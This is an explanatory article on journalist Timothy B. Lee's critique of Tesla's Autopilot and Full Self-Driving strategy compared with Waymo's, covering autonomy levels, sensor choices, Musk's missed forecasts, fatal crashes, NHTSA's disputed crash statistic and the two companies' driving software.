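# Timothy B. Lee's critique of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving strategy

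## Lee, Tesla and Waymo: the background

Timothy B. Lee is an American technology journalist who has covered self-driving cars since 2016. He is optimistic about the technology and admires the driving of Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google, but he has doubts about Tesla's strategy. Tesla sells software that a driver must supervise and plans to remove the driver later. Lee thinks this route is slower and harder than Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has said.

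Lee does not expect Tesla to fail. "I'm sure Tesla will get there eventually," he said in August 2024 on *Self-Driving Cars*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. In *Tesla's robotaxi strategy looks a lot like Waymo's* (Understanding AI, early 2025), he wrote that driverless Teslas in many regions before 2030 would not surprise him, though he thought Musk's date of 2025 unlikely. In *What I learned watching 78 videos from Tesla's Austin robotaxis* (Understanding AI, July 2025), he called the Austin launch impressive but denied that Tesla was ready to expand quickly. He subtitled *Tesla is (still) following in Waymo's footsteps* (Understanding AI, September 2025) "Scaling a robotaxi service takes years, not months."

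### Lee's work and interests

Lee has a master's degree in computer science from Princeton. According to his *About Me*, he worked at the Washington Post and Vox before rejoining the technology site Ars Technica in 2017. He began covering self-driving cars at Vox and continued at Ars, which he left in 2021 to write newsletters. In March 2023 he founded Understanding AI, a newsletter that covers self-driving cars among other subjects. In *About Timothy B. Lee*, written in the newsletter's first months, he proposed to explain how AI works and follow its effects on law, business and jobs.

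Several of Lee's ties are to Waymo's side of the dispute. In early 2025 he promoted the Ride AI summit, an industry conference in Los Angeles whose speakers included executives from Waymo and two other self-driving companies, Zoox and Wayve. He advertised it at the top of an article arguing that Tesla's strategy was coming to resemble Waymo's. He recruited speakers, conducted interviews at the event and received a percentage of ticket sales, which made up less than a tenth of his income that year, according to his *Disclosure Statement*, last updated in January 2026. In 2022 he bought shares in Ouster, which makes lidar, the laser sensor that Waymo uses and Tesla rejects. He says he will not cover Ouster while he owns the shares. He was also a paid engineering intern at Google in 2010. Four years later Google bought his brother's startup, and his brother shared some of the proceeds with the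 family.

These sums are modest and mostly old, and Lee disclosed them himself. They matter most when he has to take someone's word. In October 2024, for instance, he criticized Waymo for telling the public so little about its remote staff, but he believed co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov's assurance that those staff do not drive the cars. The sums matter less for his arguments from mileage, crash reports and missed deadlines, which anyone can check.

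### Who is responsible for the driving

Autopilot, which Tesla released in 2015, keeps a car in its lane and adjusts its speed to the traffic ahead. Full Self-Driving (FSD), the more capable paid package, also changes lanes, makes turns and responds to traffic signals, on city streets as well as highways. Tesla no longer offers Autopilot to new customers, who can subscribe only to FSD. About 1.1 million people had FSD subscriptions in April 2026, according to Axios' *Mobility's new Big Three*.

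The driver is responsible with either system. Tesla began selling a feature called "Full Self-Driving Capability" in 2016 while instructing drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, as Deccan Chronicle (2019) noted. The rules on hands have since loosened. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*, reported that Tesla still required drivers to watch the road in November 2026, and that the company had added "Supervised" to the product's name after California regulators accused it of misleading customers. In Europe, Tesla dropped the "Full Self-Driving" name after German objections and now sells the software as Tesla Assisted Driving, according to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*.

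Waymo sells rides in cars with nobody in the driver's seat, which customers call with an app. The company began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, became a separate subsidiary of Google's parent, Alphabet, in 2016 and has offered driverless rides since 2020. Google had earlier built a highway assistant much like Autopilot but dropped it. By April 2026, Axios reported, Waymo operated in 11 cities, gave 500,000 paid rides a week and had covered 200 million miles without a driver. Its cars stay inside a geofence, a mapped boundary around each service area.

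Engineers describe the difference with a scale from SAE International, a standards body. Level 2 is driver assistance, in which a human in the car remains responsible and must be ready to take over at once. At Level 4, the car drives itself within set areas and conditions, with no human in the car to supervise. FSD in customers' cars is Level 2, and Waymo's service is Level 4.

Suppose a car comes to some traffic cones standing at odd angles, and its software cannot determine whether the lane is closed. At Level 2, the car can beep, but the driver has to look, decide and steer. The driver also has to step in without a beep if the software misclassifies a closed lane as open. Lee had a similar experience in March 2024, when he drove a borrowed Tesla around San Francisco for 45 minutes with FSD on. He took over once because the car was about to hit a plastic post beside a bike lane.

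A Level 4 car has no driver to alert, so it must find a way through or slow down and stop safely, which engineers call reaching a minimal risk condition. A remote Waymo employee can then advise the car, for example by confirming that the lane is closed, but the car still controls its own driving. Dolgov told Lee that the cars remain responsible for everything related to safety and keep driving if the connection fails. Stopping is usually easy on a city street at 20 miles an hour, but on a freeway at 70 it can cause a pileup, as Lee pointed out in *Elon Musk wants to dominate robotaxis* (Understanding AI, October 2024). He wrote that Tesla had not yet had to solve this problem because every Tesla still had a human at the wheel.

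Lee sees little value in the rest of the scale. At Level 3, the car drives until it meets trouble and then hands over to a person who may not have been paying attention, which he considered "a safety nightmare". A Level 5 car can drive itself anywhere, but Lee doubts that the concept is useful, since any driverless service will have a boundary somewhere. He compared these boundaries to the limits of cell phone coverage, arguing that nobody says a phone is not a real phone because it fails in rural Alaska.

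Lee prefers a test based on liability, which is whether people injured in a crash would sue the company or the person behind the wheel. Tesla, he said, will tell the driver, "you should have been paying attention." Courts have not always held only one side responsible, and in 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla partly liable for a fatal crash involving Autopilot. But the test still shows how a very good Level 2 system differs from a Level 4 one. The company relies on the driver to act when needed, even if that is rare.

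### Cameras, radar and lidar

The two companies also disagree about sensors. Camera images have the color and fine detail a car needs to read signs, traffic lights and lane markings, but they don't measure distance directly. Software has to estimate it, for example from how an object's size and position change between frames. Radar sends out radio waves and measures their reflections, which gives the distance and speed of objects at low resolution. Lidar times reflected laser pulses to build a detailed three-dimensional picture, day or night.

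Cameras, lidar and radar each have weaknesses, so most developers have combined them. In *Seeing Like a Sedan*, a history of the dispute, Miller gives the example of Stanley, the Stanford car that won a desert race in 2005. When dust blinded its camera and lidar, its radar could still detect metal obstacles.

At an event for investors in Palo Alto on April 22, 2019, Musk argued against lidar, partly because of its cost. *Tesla touts lidar-free autonomy* (2019), published by the trade site Optics.org, reported that he called lidar "expensive" and "unnecessary" and compared a car with many such sensors to a body with "a whole bunch of expensive appendices". By Miller's figures, a Waymo car may have carried more than $100,000 worth of sensors and computers in 2019, while Tesla's equipment added perhaps $2,000 to the price of a car.

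The other part was an argument that lidar is redundant. Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, told the same audience that roads are designed for human sight, with visual signs, lights and markings, and that people drive without lasers. Any self-driving car therefore has to interpret camera images well. Tesla's engineers held that a neural network that can do this can also learn to judge depth from the images. Musk concluded that "once you've solved vision", lidar is "worthless". Karpathy called lidar a "crutch" that gave developers a false sense of progress. Musk did not object to lidar in general, and mentioned that his rocket company, SpaceX, had developed its own to dock spacecraft.

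Cheap hardware also let Tesla put cameras on every car it sold and collect examples of rare events from about half a million of them. Miller puts Tesla's total in 2019 at over a billion miles, driven by cars with Autopilot, compared with roughly 10 million for Waymo.

Musk's argument that lidar is redundant depends on cameras and software first matching a careful human driver in all conditions. If they can, lidar may well add little. Until then, a company that wants to remove the driver has a good reason to pay for a sensor that measures distance directly and works in the dark. The comparison with human eyes is also inexact because, as Miller notes, eyes have receptors specialized for low light that cameras lack. Musk's argument is therefore better as a prediction of where the technology will end up than as a reason to expect Tesla to get there first.

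Tesla's cars still had radar at the time, but in 2021 the company began to remove it from some models and rely on cameras alone, as IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* reported. Musk also predicted in 2019 that his competitors were "all going to dump lidar", but Waymo still uses it seven years later.

### Musk's forecasts, 2016 to 2024

Lee's distrust of Tesla's dates rests on a long record of claims by Musk. At the Code conference in June 2016, Musk called autonomous driving "basically a solved problem", according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the news agency UNIAN. That October, he said he expected a Tesla to drive from Los Angeles to New York "without the need for a single touch" on the wheel, Reuters reported. At the 2019 investor event, he predicted more than a million robotaxis within the following year, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk predicts Tesla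 will have "robotaxis" on the road next year*. Owners would lend their cars to a Tesla ride-hailing app, and Tesla would keep 25 to 30 percent of the fares.

| When and where Musk spoke | Forecast | What had happened by that date |
|---|---|---|
| June 2016, Code conference | "Complete autonomy" in less than two years, so by mid-2018 | Tesla's cars still needed a driver's supervision |
| October 2016, call with reporters | Los Angeles to New York with no touch of the wheel by the end of 2017 | No such drive; in February 2018 Musk put it three to six months away |
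| April 2019, investor event | More than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | No robotaxis; a test version of FSD went to selected drivers in October 2020 |
| July 2020, Shanghai AI conference | Basic functions of Level 5 complete by the end of 2020 | The same small test, with drivers supervising |
| January 2021, earnings call | A car that drives itself more reliably than a human by the end of 2021 | FSD still needed supervision |
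| July 2023, Shanghai AI conference | Level 4 or 5 by the end of 2023 | FSD still needed supervision; Tesla put "Supervised" in its name in early 2024 |
| October 2024, unveiling of the Cybercab robotaxi | FSD without supervision in Texas and California in 2025 | A robotaxi service in Austin from June 2025, with safety monitors aboard; customers' cars still needed supervision |

Musk was more accurate when he forecast the release of a supervised product. In August 2022 he hoped to release FSD widely in the United States by the end of the year, and that November Tesla opened the test version to every buyer in North America. He has also acknowledged his mistakes at times, saying in July 2023, "I've been wrong in the past, I may be wrong this time."

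FSD was still nowhere near ready for a permit in 2024, so regulators do not explain the delay, although many of the forecasts came with a caveat about them. Lee cited an independent evaluation from that year in which a human had to intervene about once every 13 miles. In 2016 Musk had allowed regulators at least a year more than the engineers, and Fortune (2019) reported that the robotaxis forecast for 2020 were "pending regulatory approval". In January 2025 Musk made a similar forecast, for many regions of the country by the end of that year. Tesla's target for unsupervised driving in customers' cars is now the second quarter of 2027, and only for cars that their owners add to its geofenced robotaxi fleet (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*).

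Waymo made the same mistake on a smaller scale, and Lee bases his own expectations about timing on its experience. Google told California regulators that its test drivers had needed to take over only once every 5,000 miles in 2016. By Lee's account, Waymo's managers sincerely believed they were close to a nationwide service, and in 2018 they arranged to buy about 60,000 vehicles. The service Waymo opened that year used safety drivers for about two more years, and then stayed very small through 2021.

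Lee is not certain why it took so long, but he suspects rare situations such as crash scenes, where a police officer might wave traffic the wrong way down a street. A car might meet one only once in 10,000 or 100,000 miles. These situations hardly matter with a safety driver aboard, but a driverless fleet that copes 99.9 percent of the time, he said, is "still getting stuck all the time". In August 2024 he judged that Tesla was just starting a stage that had taken Waymo about five years. He may have been generous to Tesla. Google's 5,000 miles between takeovers and Tesla's 13 aren't directly comparable because, as Lee warned, Google had probably left harmless takeovers out of its count, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

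## Autopilot crashes and the case against supervised autonomy, 2016 to 2023

A Level 2 system depends on a driver who keeps watching the road. From 2016 on, a series of fatal crashes suggested that some Autopilot users did not. Lee started his early case against Tesla's strategy from that weakness.

### The deaths of Josh Brown and Walter Huang

On May 7, 2016, Josh Brown was driving a Tesla Model S along a divided highway near Williston, Florida, with Autopilot on and the cruise speed set to 74 miles an hour. A truck coming the other way turned left across his path. Neither Brown nor the car braked. The car went under the trailer, which tore off the roof and killed him. Tesla had not designed Autopilot to detect vehicles crossing from the side.

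Brown used Autopilot for 37 minutes on that trip and had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time, according to EHS Today's *NTSB*, a trade-press account of the federal investigation. The car monitored his attention only by detecting small forces on the steering wheel. NTSB investigators found that above 45 miles an hour, his version of the software waited one to five minutes before its first warning, and touching the wheel restarted the sequence. Tesla's manual told owners to keep their hands on the wheel at all times and to use the steering feature only on limited-access highways, but the software did little to enforce either rule. Brown's highway had ordinary intersections, yet Autopilot would have let him set a speed of up to 90 miles an hour.

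The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes but cannot order carmakers to change anything. In *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems*, it blamed the truck driver for failing to yield and Brown for relying too much on the automation. It also found that Autopilot's design had contributed to the crash by letting Brown disengage from driving for so long. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said the system gave the driver "far too much leeway" to look away (Fortune, 2019).

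Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, died in March 2018 in Mountain View, California, after Autopilot steered his Model X into the wedge of pavement between diverging highway lanes and sped up toward the barrier at the end. Huang had a game running on his phone, and the car detected no hands on the wheel in the last six seconds. He had told his family that the car had veered toward the same barrier before, so he knew about the fault and still wasn't watching when it recurred. The NTSB blamed both the steering error and Huang's distraction, and again criticized how Tesla monitored drivers.

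When the NTSB finished investigating the Huang crash in February 2020, Tesla had gone 882 days without formally answering the recommendations from the Brown investigation (Duffy, 2020). The board had asked for better driver monitoring and limits on where drivers could use systems like Autopilot. Meanwhile, in 2019, another Tesla on Autopilot had driven under another crossing truck in Delray Beach, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The NTSB gave almost the same explanation for that crash as for Brown's.

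Tesla answered that Autopilot was safer per mile than the average human driver. For two years, it could also cite a government figure.

### The claim of 40 percent fewer crashes

NHTSA, which can seek recalls, opened its own investigation after Brown's death and closed it in January 2017 without seeking one. In its closing report, NHTSA (2017) compared crash rates before and after Tesla installed Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps the car in its lane. The agency counted the crashes in which an airbag deployed among 43,781 cars and divided by the miles driven. It found about 1.3 crashes per million miles before Autosteer and 0.8 after, a drop of almost 40 percent. Musk repeated the figure on Twitter the same day.

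In May 2018, Lee disputed NHTSA's comparison of Tesla crash rates before and after Autosteer was installed, in an Ars Technica article headlined *Sorry Elon Musk, there's no clear evidence Autopilot saves lives*. Tesla had introduced automatic emergency braking and collision warnings shortly before Autosteer, so some of the "before" miles came from cars without those features. This is a serious problem because, as The Drive pointed out, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety had found that the two features together cut frontal collisions by about 40 percent. NHTSA had also counted all driving after installation, whether or not Autosteer was on. Lee reported that the agency was now calling its own comparison "cursory".

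Nobody outside NHTSA and Tesla could check the arithmetic until Quality Control Systems Corp., a small Maryland statistics firm, sued for the data. NHTSA had refused to release it, saying this could do Tesla "substantial competitive harm", but relented in November 2018. The firm published its findings in *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019). The main problem was that Tesla had not supplied the exact odometer reading when Autosteer was installed for most of the cars, and NHTSA had treated many of the unrecorded miles as if nobody had driven them.

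Suppose 100 cars each drive 10,000 miles before getting Autosteer and 10,000 miles after, with two crashes in each period. The true rate is two crashes per million miles in both periods. If half the cars have no odometer reading from the time of installation, and an analyst enters their earlier mileage as zero but still counts their earlier crashes, the "before" rate becomes two crashes in 500,000 miles, or four per million. Autosteer then seems to have halved the crash rate, although it had no effect, and more missing readings would make the apparent improvement larger.

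NHTSA's spreadsheet contained this error on a large scale:

| Mileage records for the cars | Cars | Airbag crashes and miles before Autosteer | Airbag crashes and miles after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact reading at installation | 5,714 | 32 in 42.0 million | 64 in 52.8 million |
| One reading before installation and a later one after it, with a gap between | 8,881 | 36 in 22.7 million | 45 in 63.2 million |
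| Only a reading some time after installation | 14,260 | 15 in zero | 46 in 78.4 million |
| No reading around installation; NHTSA assumed Autosteer from new | 14,791 | 3 in zero | 32 in 41.5 million |
| All cars, including 135 others | 43,781 | 86 in 64.8 million | 192 in 235.9 million |

Eighteen of the 86 "before" crashes therefore had no corresponding mileage. The 8,881 cars with a gap are nearly as serious a problem, because the gap contains 2.6 times as many miles as NHTSA counted before installation. The group's crash rate rose from about 0.44 to 0.71 per million miles if all of those miles came before Autosteer, but fell from about 1.6 to 0.37 if they all came after. The records don't show which is closer to the truth.

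Only the 5,714 cars with an exact mileage reading allow a clean comparison, and their crash rate rose by 59 percent, from 0.76 to 1.21 crashes per million miles. The increase does not establish that Autosteer caused more crashes. These cars were 13 percent of the total, and the firm declined to vouch for Tesla's data. The sample also excluded cars wrecked before Autosteer arrived, so the "before" rate looks too low. NHTSA never asked about cars of the same models without Autopilot, the obvious control group. In insurance records, the Highway Loss Data Institute found 13 percent fewer collision claims with Autopilot enabled, but no significant change in injury claims.

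Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, told Insurance Journal (2019) that an overworked agency had done a "back of the envelope calculation" that then took on more weight than anyone intended. Lee had concluded more narrowly in 2018 that there was no clear evidence either way, and his conclusion held up well.

### Google's commuters and Lee's argument of 2019

On March 7, 2019, Lee published an analysis of Tesla's whole strategy in Ars Technica. He started from changes to Tesla's website, which Safety Attorney's *Tesla's autopilot is just a driver-assistance system* (2019) describes. Tesla had replaced the headline "Full Self-Driving Hardware on All Cars" with "Future of Driving" and removed a sentence about a Tesla ride-sharing network. It had also added a disclaimer that made unsupervised use dependent on "billions of miles of experience". Lee read these changes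 as Tesla's clearest admission so far that it had failed to deliver what Musk had promised, and he expected Autopilot to remain a driver-assistance system for some time. Six weeks later, Musk forecast a million robotaxis.

Lee began his explanation of the failure with Google's experience. Around 2012 the company had a highway assistant called AutoPilot, well before Tesla used the name. It recruited dozens of employees with long highway commutes to try it, according to Crider (2020). They could take their hands off the wheel but had to watch the road, and cameras in the cars recorded whether they did. Some played with their phones or put on makeup, and one fell asleep. Google ended the trial after a few weeks. Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Asked People To Test Its Semi-Autonomous Car Tech* quotes a speech in which John Krafcik, later Waymo's chief executive, said that drivers had become "too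 comfortable, too quickly". In his view, a better assistant makes the problem worse because people trust it more.

Google therefore gave up on sharing the work with a driver. *The Handoff Problem (Updated)* (2026), on DSHR's Blog, reproduces the journalist John Markoff's account of how the company turned to a slow car with no steering wheel or pedals. By 2019 this had led to a taxi service in the suburbs of Phoenix, which have wide streets and little rain. The choice made the technical problem smaller because a taxi company can pick one easy place, learn it thoroughly and expand from there, whereas a carmaker's customers drive wherever they like. A taxi can also carry expensive sensors, since it earns money all day. Most of Google's rivals, including General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, made the same choice.

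Lee argued that Tesla could not easily start again with lidar and a taxi fleet in one suburb, as other companies had. Since 2016 it had been selling "full self-driving" packages on the promise that its cars already had the hardware they needed. To change course, it would have had to tell those customers that the promise was wrong, and perhaps refund them or refit their cars.

Google's trial is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. It lasted weeks, the company published no data, and Krafcik told the story to German carmakers he wanted as partners. But the behavior is plausible. Lee said on The Cognitive Revolution that by his fifth or sixth ride in a Waymo he was reading a book or looking at his phone. This did no harm because nobody needed him to watch the road, but it might have in a Tesla.

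### Emergency vehicles, the recall and the Miami verdict

NHTSA took several years to reach a similar view of Autopilot's drivers. In August 2021 it opened an investigation into Teslas that had hit parked fire trucks, police cars and other vehicles at emergency scenes. One had run into the back of a fire truck near Los Angeles in January 2018. Stationary obstacles are hard for many driver-assistance systems, partly because designers filter out radar signals from objects that don't move so that the car doesn't brake for every sign and bridge. By August 2021 NHTSA had sent special teams to 31 crashes involving driver assistance, 25 of them with Autopilot, according to DSHR's Blog (2021). That proportion partly reflects how many Teslas had such a system and how much their owners used it.

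By June 2022 the agency had 16 of these crashes and found that on average Autopilot had given up control less than a second before impact. Tesla was probably not keeping crashes out of its statistics this way, as headlines such as *Tesla Accused of Shutting Off Autopilot Moments Before Impact* hinted, since it counts a crash if Autopilot was on at any time in the five seconds before it. The more important implication is that a driver who relies on the car to recognize trouble has less than a second to react. In the crashes with video, the emergency scene had been in view for about eight seconds on average. Tesla's main test of attention, whether drivers had their hands on the wheel, was the wrong measure. In eleven crashes with detailed data, every driver had hands on the wheel shortly before impact, but none tried to avoid the crash between five and two seconds beforehand.

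In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States, while disputing NHTSA's analysis. The remedy was a software update with more prominent warnings and stricter checks on drivers' attention. NHTSA closed its investigation the following April. It had found 211 crashes in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit something ahead that an attentive driver could have avoided or hit less hard, and at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Autopilot seemed to have played a part.

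NHTSA also opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because updated cars were still crashing. It sent Tesla an 18-page letter asking how it had used behavioral science in designing Autopilot, which jobs involved evaluating human behavior, and whether those jobs still existed. Tesla was laying off about a tenth of its staff at the time. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who had advised NHTSA, told the Associated Press that the agency's leaders now seemed convinced there was a problem (Fortune, 2024).

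In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla partly responsible for one such crash. In 2019 George McGee dropped his phone while driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, and bent down to find it. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. The car ran past the end of the road at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend. The jury assigned two thirds of the blame to McGee and one third to Tesla, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

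This evidence strongly supports the worry that people stop paying attention, but it does not establish that Autopilot made driving more dangerous overall, because nobody has a good count of the crashes it prevented. Tesla argued in *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety* (2024) that withholding a system that saves lives would be "morally indefensible." Its evidence is the low number of crashes per mile on Autopilot, but drivers use Autopilot mostly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile anyway. Carmakers can also counter inattention by monitoring drivers. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Lee for The Cognitive Revolution, drove a Tesla with FSD for eight hours in the summer of 2023 and found its camera-based driver monitoring very strict. He also let FSD drive at 84 miles an hour in a 70 zone, at night in the rain, because the car's owner had left it set to exceed the limit by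 20 percent.

### The case for growing into autonomy

Tesla and Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes cameras and chips for driver assistance, reached the opposite conclusion from Google. They held that a company should sell driver assistance to millions of people and improve it until the car no longer needs a driver. Sales would pay for the engineering, and customers' cars would supply the data. Mobileye supplied the first version of Autopilot and fell out with Tesla after Brown's death. It also wanted to start with driver assistance, but planned to add a separate system of radar and lidar before removing the driver. Its example therefore supports Tesla's business model better than it supports Tesla's choice of sensors.

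Karpathy left Tesla in 2022. In an October 2025 interview quoted in Strange Cosmos' *Self-driving cars aren’t nearly a solved problem*, he still considered Tesla's approach "much more scalable" than Waymo's, but added that the contest had yet to play out.

Lee accepts that the data may be a real advantage. Tesla can ask its cars for, say, pictures of vehicles with bicycles strapped to the back, and each car searches its own recordings for matches. He objects that Tesla can miss how its software would handle the moments that matter most for driverless operation. An owner who sees a crash scene ahead will probably switch FSD off before reaching it. Tesla can still record what the owner does next, but it doesn't find out what its software would have done, or whether that would have left everyone stuck three seconds later. A professional safety driver can let the software continue until it makes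 a mistake. Tesla could hire such drivers too, so this is an argument against relying on customers alone.

### FSD on city streets, and a "different market"

Tesla's biggest step in this strategy came in October 2020, when it gave a few customers the test version of FSD for city streets. The release notes warned that the car "may do the wrong thing at the worst time" and told drivers not to become complacent. Mind Matters (2020) observed that driver assistance usually aims to make driving less stressful, but that this product required more care than driving without it.

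Early versions of FSD needed intervention often enough to keep drivers alert. Brad Templeton, a former consultant to Google's car project, gave the software an F in Brad Ideas' *I get and review Tesla FSD* because he had to intervene so often on anything but a straight road. He compared it with the Uber prototype that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, when Uber's cars needed an intervention about every 13 miles. Uber's safety driver had been streaming a television show on a phone. If an intervention every 13 miles was not enough to keep a paid safety driver attentive, ordinary owners will probably find it harder to stay attentive as FSD improves.

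In November 2020 Tesla's lawyers told California's Department of Motor Vehicles that the city-streets feature was Level 2 and that the finished release would be too. Musk was telling investors something very different. Lee set out a view similar to the lawyers' in 2023, in a passage reposted on the Tesla Club Sweden forum. He wrote that he saw Tesla in a different market from Waymo and Cruise. In his view, it was building a driver-assistance system, perhaps a better one than other carmakers had, and there was nothing wrong with that.

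Tesla's fans often replied that FSD worked on freeways and Waymo's taxis did not. Lee thought this was a misunderstanding, because Waymo had tested on freeways for more than a decade with safety drivers, and Tesla also had a human behind every wheel. The companies differed in how much risk they would take without a driver. Lee expected Tesla to begin driverless operation in easier areas and expand gradually, as Waymo had, and did not believe it could one day "flip a switch" and make all its cars driverless. He also expected Tesla to meet problems that its customers had always dealt with, such as fire hoses and caution tape across a street.

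Lee also judged from videos that FSD was about as good as Waymo's cars were in 2016. Drivers in those videos often took over, so his assessment was probably too favorable to Tesla, as was his similar comparison in 2024.

Lee wrongly concluded that Tesla was not serious about driverless taxis. A driverless taxi company needs local crews to rescue stranded cars and relationships with regulators, police and firefighters, and Lee could find no sign that Tesla was preparing any of this. Two years later, Tesla opened a robotaxi service in part of one city.

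## Lee's comparison of Tesla with Waymo, 2024 and 2025

In March 2024 Tesla released version 12.3 of FSD, a major upgrade, and in April Musk announced that the company would unveil a robotaxi that summer. Lee tried Tesla's and Waymo's cars in San Francisco in late March and published his comparison in May as *On self driving, Waymo is playing chess while Tesla plays checkers* (Understanding AI, 2024). He tested a borrowed Model X running the new software for 45 minutes and had to intervene twice. He noticed no mistakes in more than two hours of driverless Waymo rides.

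Lee's test was too short to show much about how safe Waymo's cars are. If they averaged 15 miles an hour, he rode about 30 miles in them. A car that made a mistake every 100 miles on average, a terrible record for a driverless car, would still have a 74 percent chance of completing 30 miles without one. Lee was also a passenger, so he may have missed errors that a driver would have noticed, and Waymo declined to tell him whether its remote staff had helped. The cars also avoided freeways. One trip took 28 minutes on city streets, and Lee estimated that a human driver would have taken about 15 minutes by freeway.

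The Tesla result is more informative, because two interventions in roughly 11 miles are enough to show that this version could not drive unsupervised. For Waymo, the better evidence was the size of its service. A commenter on Understanding AI pointed out that the company was giving 50,000 rides a week with nobody behind the wheel.

### How Waymo removed the driver

Waymo started with safety drivers, who took over when the software made a mistake and wrote down what had happened. Engineers used these reports to improve the software. But as the software got better, Waymo had to pay more to find each new fault.

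Lee compared software that makes an error every 50 miles with software that makes one every 5,000. If a safety driver covers 150 miles in a working day, and the driver and car together cost $450 a day, the worse software produces three errors a day, at $150 each. The better software takes 33 working days to produce one error, at a cost of $15,000. A hundredfold improvement in the software therefore makes each error a hundred times more expensive to find, whatever the daily cost. Lee concluded that Waymo could not have afforded to keep safety drivers until it had proved its cars safer than human drivers.

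Waymo went driverless in the easy Phoenix suburbs in October 2020 and programmed its cars to stop and request remote assistance whenever they could not confidently determine that it was safe to proceed. The company then moved to harder places, offering commercial rides in San Francisco in 2023. It waited until January 2024 to begin driverless tests on freeways, in Phoenix.

In San Francisco in 2023, driverless cars from Waymo and Cruise got stuck at emergency scenes and obstructed firefighters. Waymo trained thousands of first responders to deal with its cars, and let them talk to its remote staff from the car or drive the car away themselves. City officials could also put a geofence around an emergency. Firefighters' complaints had fallen by early 2024, partly because Cruise had stopped operating in the city.

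This method depends on the software detecting when it can't handle a situation. If it wrongly judges that it can, the car won't stop and request help. Waymo reported about a quarter as many injury crashes as comparable human drivers over its first 7 million driverless miles, which suggests that it had this problem under reasonable control.

### Customers' data and the "bitter lesson"

Tesla's customers test its software, so the company doesn't have to pay safety drivers to find faults. But Lee's May 2024 article pointed out that customers rarely document what went wrong, whereas Waymo's safety drivers do. Tesla's data also has gaps when owners switch FSD off.

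An Understanding AI reader had a good answer to this. Tesla can run its software in the background on every car, whoever is driving, and compare its choices with the driver's. Over thousands of cars, differences in driving style should average out. A commenter who appears to be Lee agreed that this would work for staying in a lane or stopping at a stop sign, but said it would be much harder for a police officer's hand signals, because each example has a different officer, different gestures and a different arrangement of cars. The reader then suggested that Tesla could flag unusual scenes automatically and have people label each new type once. That seems a reasonable way to make up for the missing notes, but it doesn't show how reliable the resulting software would be.

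Tesla's supporters often cite "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. Sutton argued that general learning methods, given enough data and computing power, tend to beat systems that researchers build around their own insights. Supporters conclude that Tesla, with its neural networks and millions of cars, should overtake Waymo, which they see as dependent on handwritten rules.

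Lee replied that Waymo had largely given up handwritten rules. In Understanding AI in October 2024, he described Tesla's and Waymo's histories as quite similar. By 2019 both companies used neural networks to recognize objects but older methods to predict what other road users would do and to plan the car's path. Both later moved to neural networks for all of these tasks. Karpathy recalled that when he joined Tesla in 2017, two people were training neural networks on a workstation under a desk.

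Lee also denied that Sutton's argument guarantees any particular level of reliability. Language models improved enormously with scale, but in 2024 they still made things up, miscounted objects and misread clocks. Such errors are tolerable when a person checks the output, but a driverless car has nobody aboard to do so. FSD might therefore learn to handle intersections well and still make mistakes such as driving into wet cement.

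The logic still holds, but the examples are dated. In May 2024, Lee thought that emergency scenes sometimes required reasoning far beyond the AI of the time. By December 2025, he reported that Waymo was using a version of Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, to help its cars with unusual scenes. Sutton's supporters can fairly cite this as evidence for their view, although it helps Waymo as much as Tesla.

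### Waymo's three-part network

Lee described the newer system in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* (December 2025), relying on Waymo's publications and an interview with Dolgov. It has three parts:

- The sensor fusion encoder works fast. It matches lidar's distance measurements to the pixels in camera images and divides the scene into objects, such as cars, pedestrians and cones. Lee suspects that it represents each object as a list of numbers whose meaning the network learns in training.
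- The vision-language model, which Waymo trained using Gemini, interprets the scene as a whole. It is better suited to a police officer waving traffic around a crash, but models of this kind can be slow and can misplace or overlook objects.
- The world decoder combines the output of the other two and chooses what the car should do.

Waymo trains the three parts together. When the decoder's output differs from what happened in a recorded drive, the error adjusts the decoder and then passes back to adjust the other parts. Tesla also uses this method, called end-to-end training. Dragomir Anguelov, who works on AI at Waymo, pointed out that the term describes how a company trains a system, not how many parts the system has.

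Separate parts make safety validation easier because engineers know what each one should produce. If a car brakes too late for a pedestrian, engineers can check whether the encoder detected her. If it did, the fault is probably in the choice of action. They can also run the encoder on recorded scenes and count the pedestrians it misses, including those who stayed on the sidewalk. If a single network turns images directly into steering and braking, engineers may not discover that it misses pedestrians until one steps into the road. Testing the parts does not prove that they work well together, so Waymo still has to test the whole car.

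Dolgov told Lee that a single network makes it easy to get started but is "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, agreed that the company's earlier modular software was much easier to debug. Tesla gave up the modular software because its engineers found it very hard to write human values into code.

Lee thought the design differences were overrated. He argued that if Waymo deleted its sensor fusion encoder, the rest of its system would closely resemble those of Tesla and Wayve. He also wondered whether Tesla and Wayve were playing down the separate parts in their own software, since investors like the story of one simple network. Wayve's diagram, for instance, includes a "safety expert sub-system" that he could find no details about.

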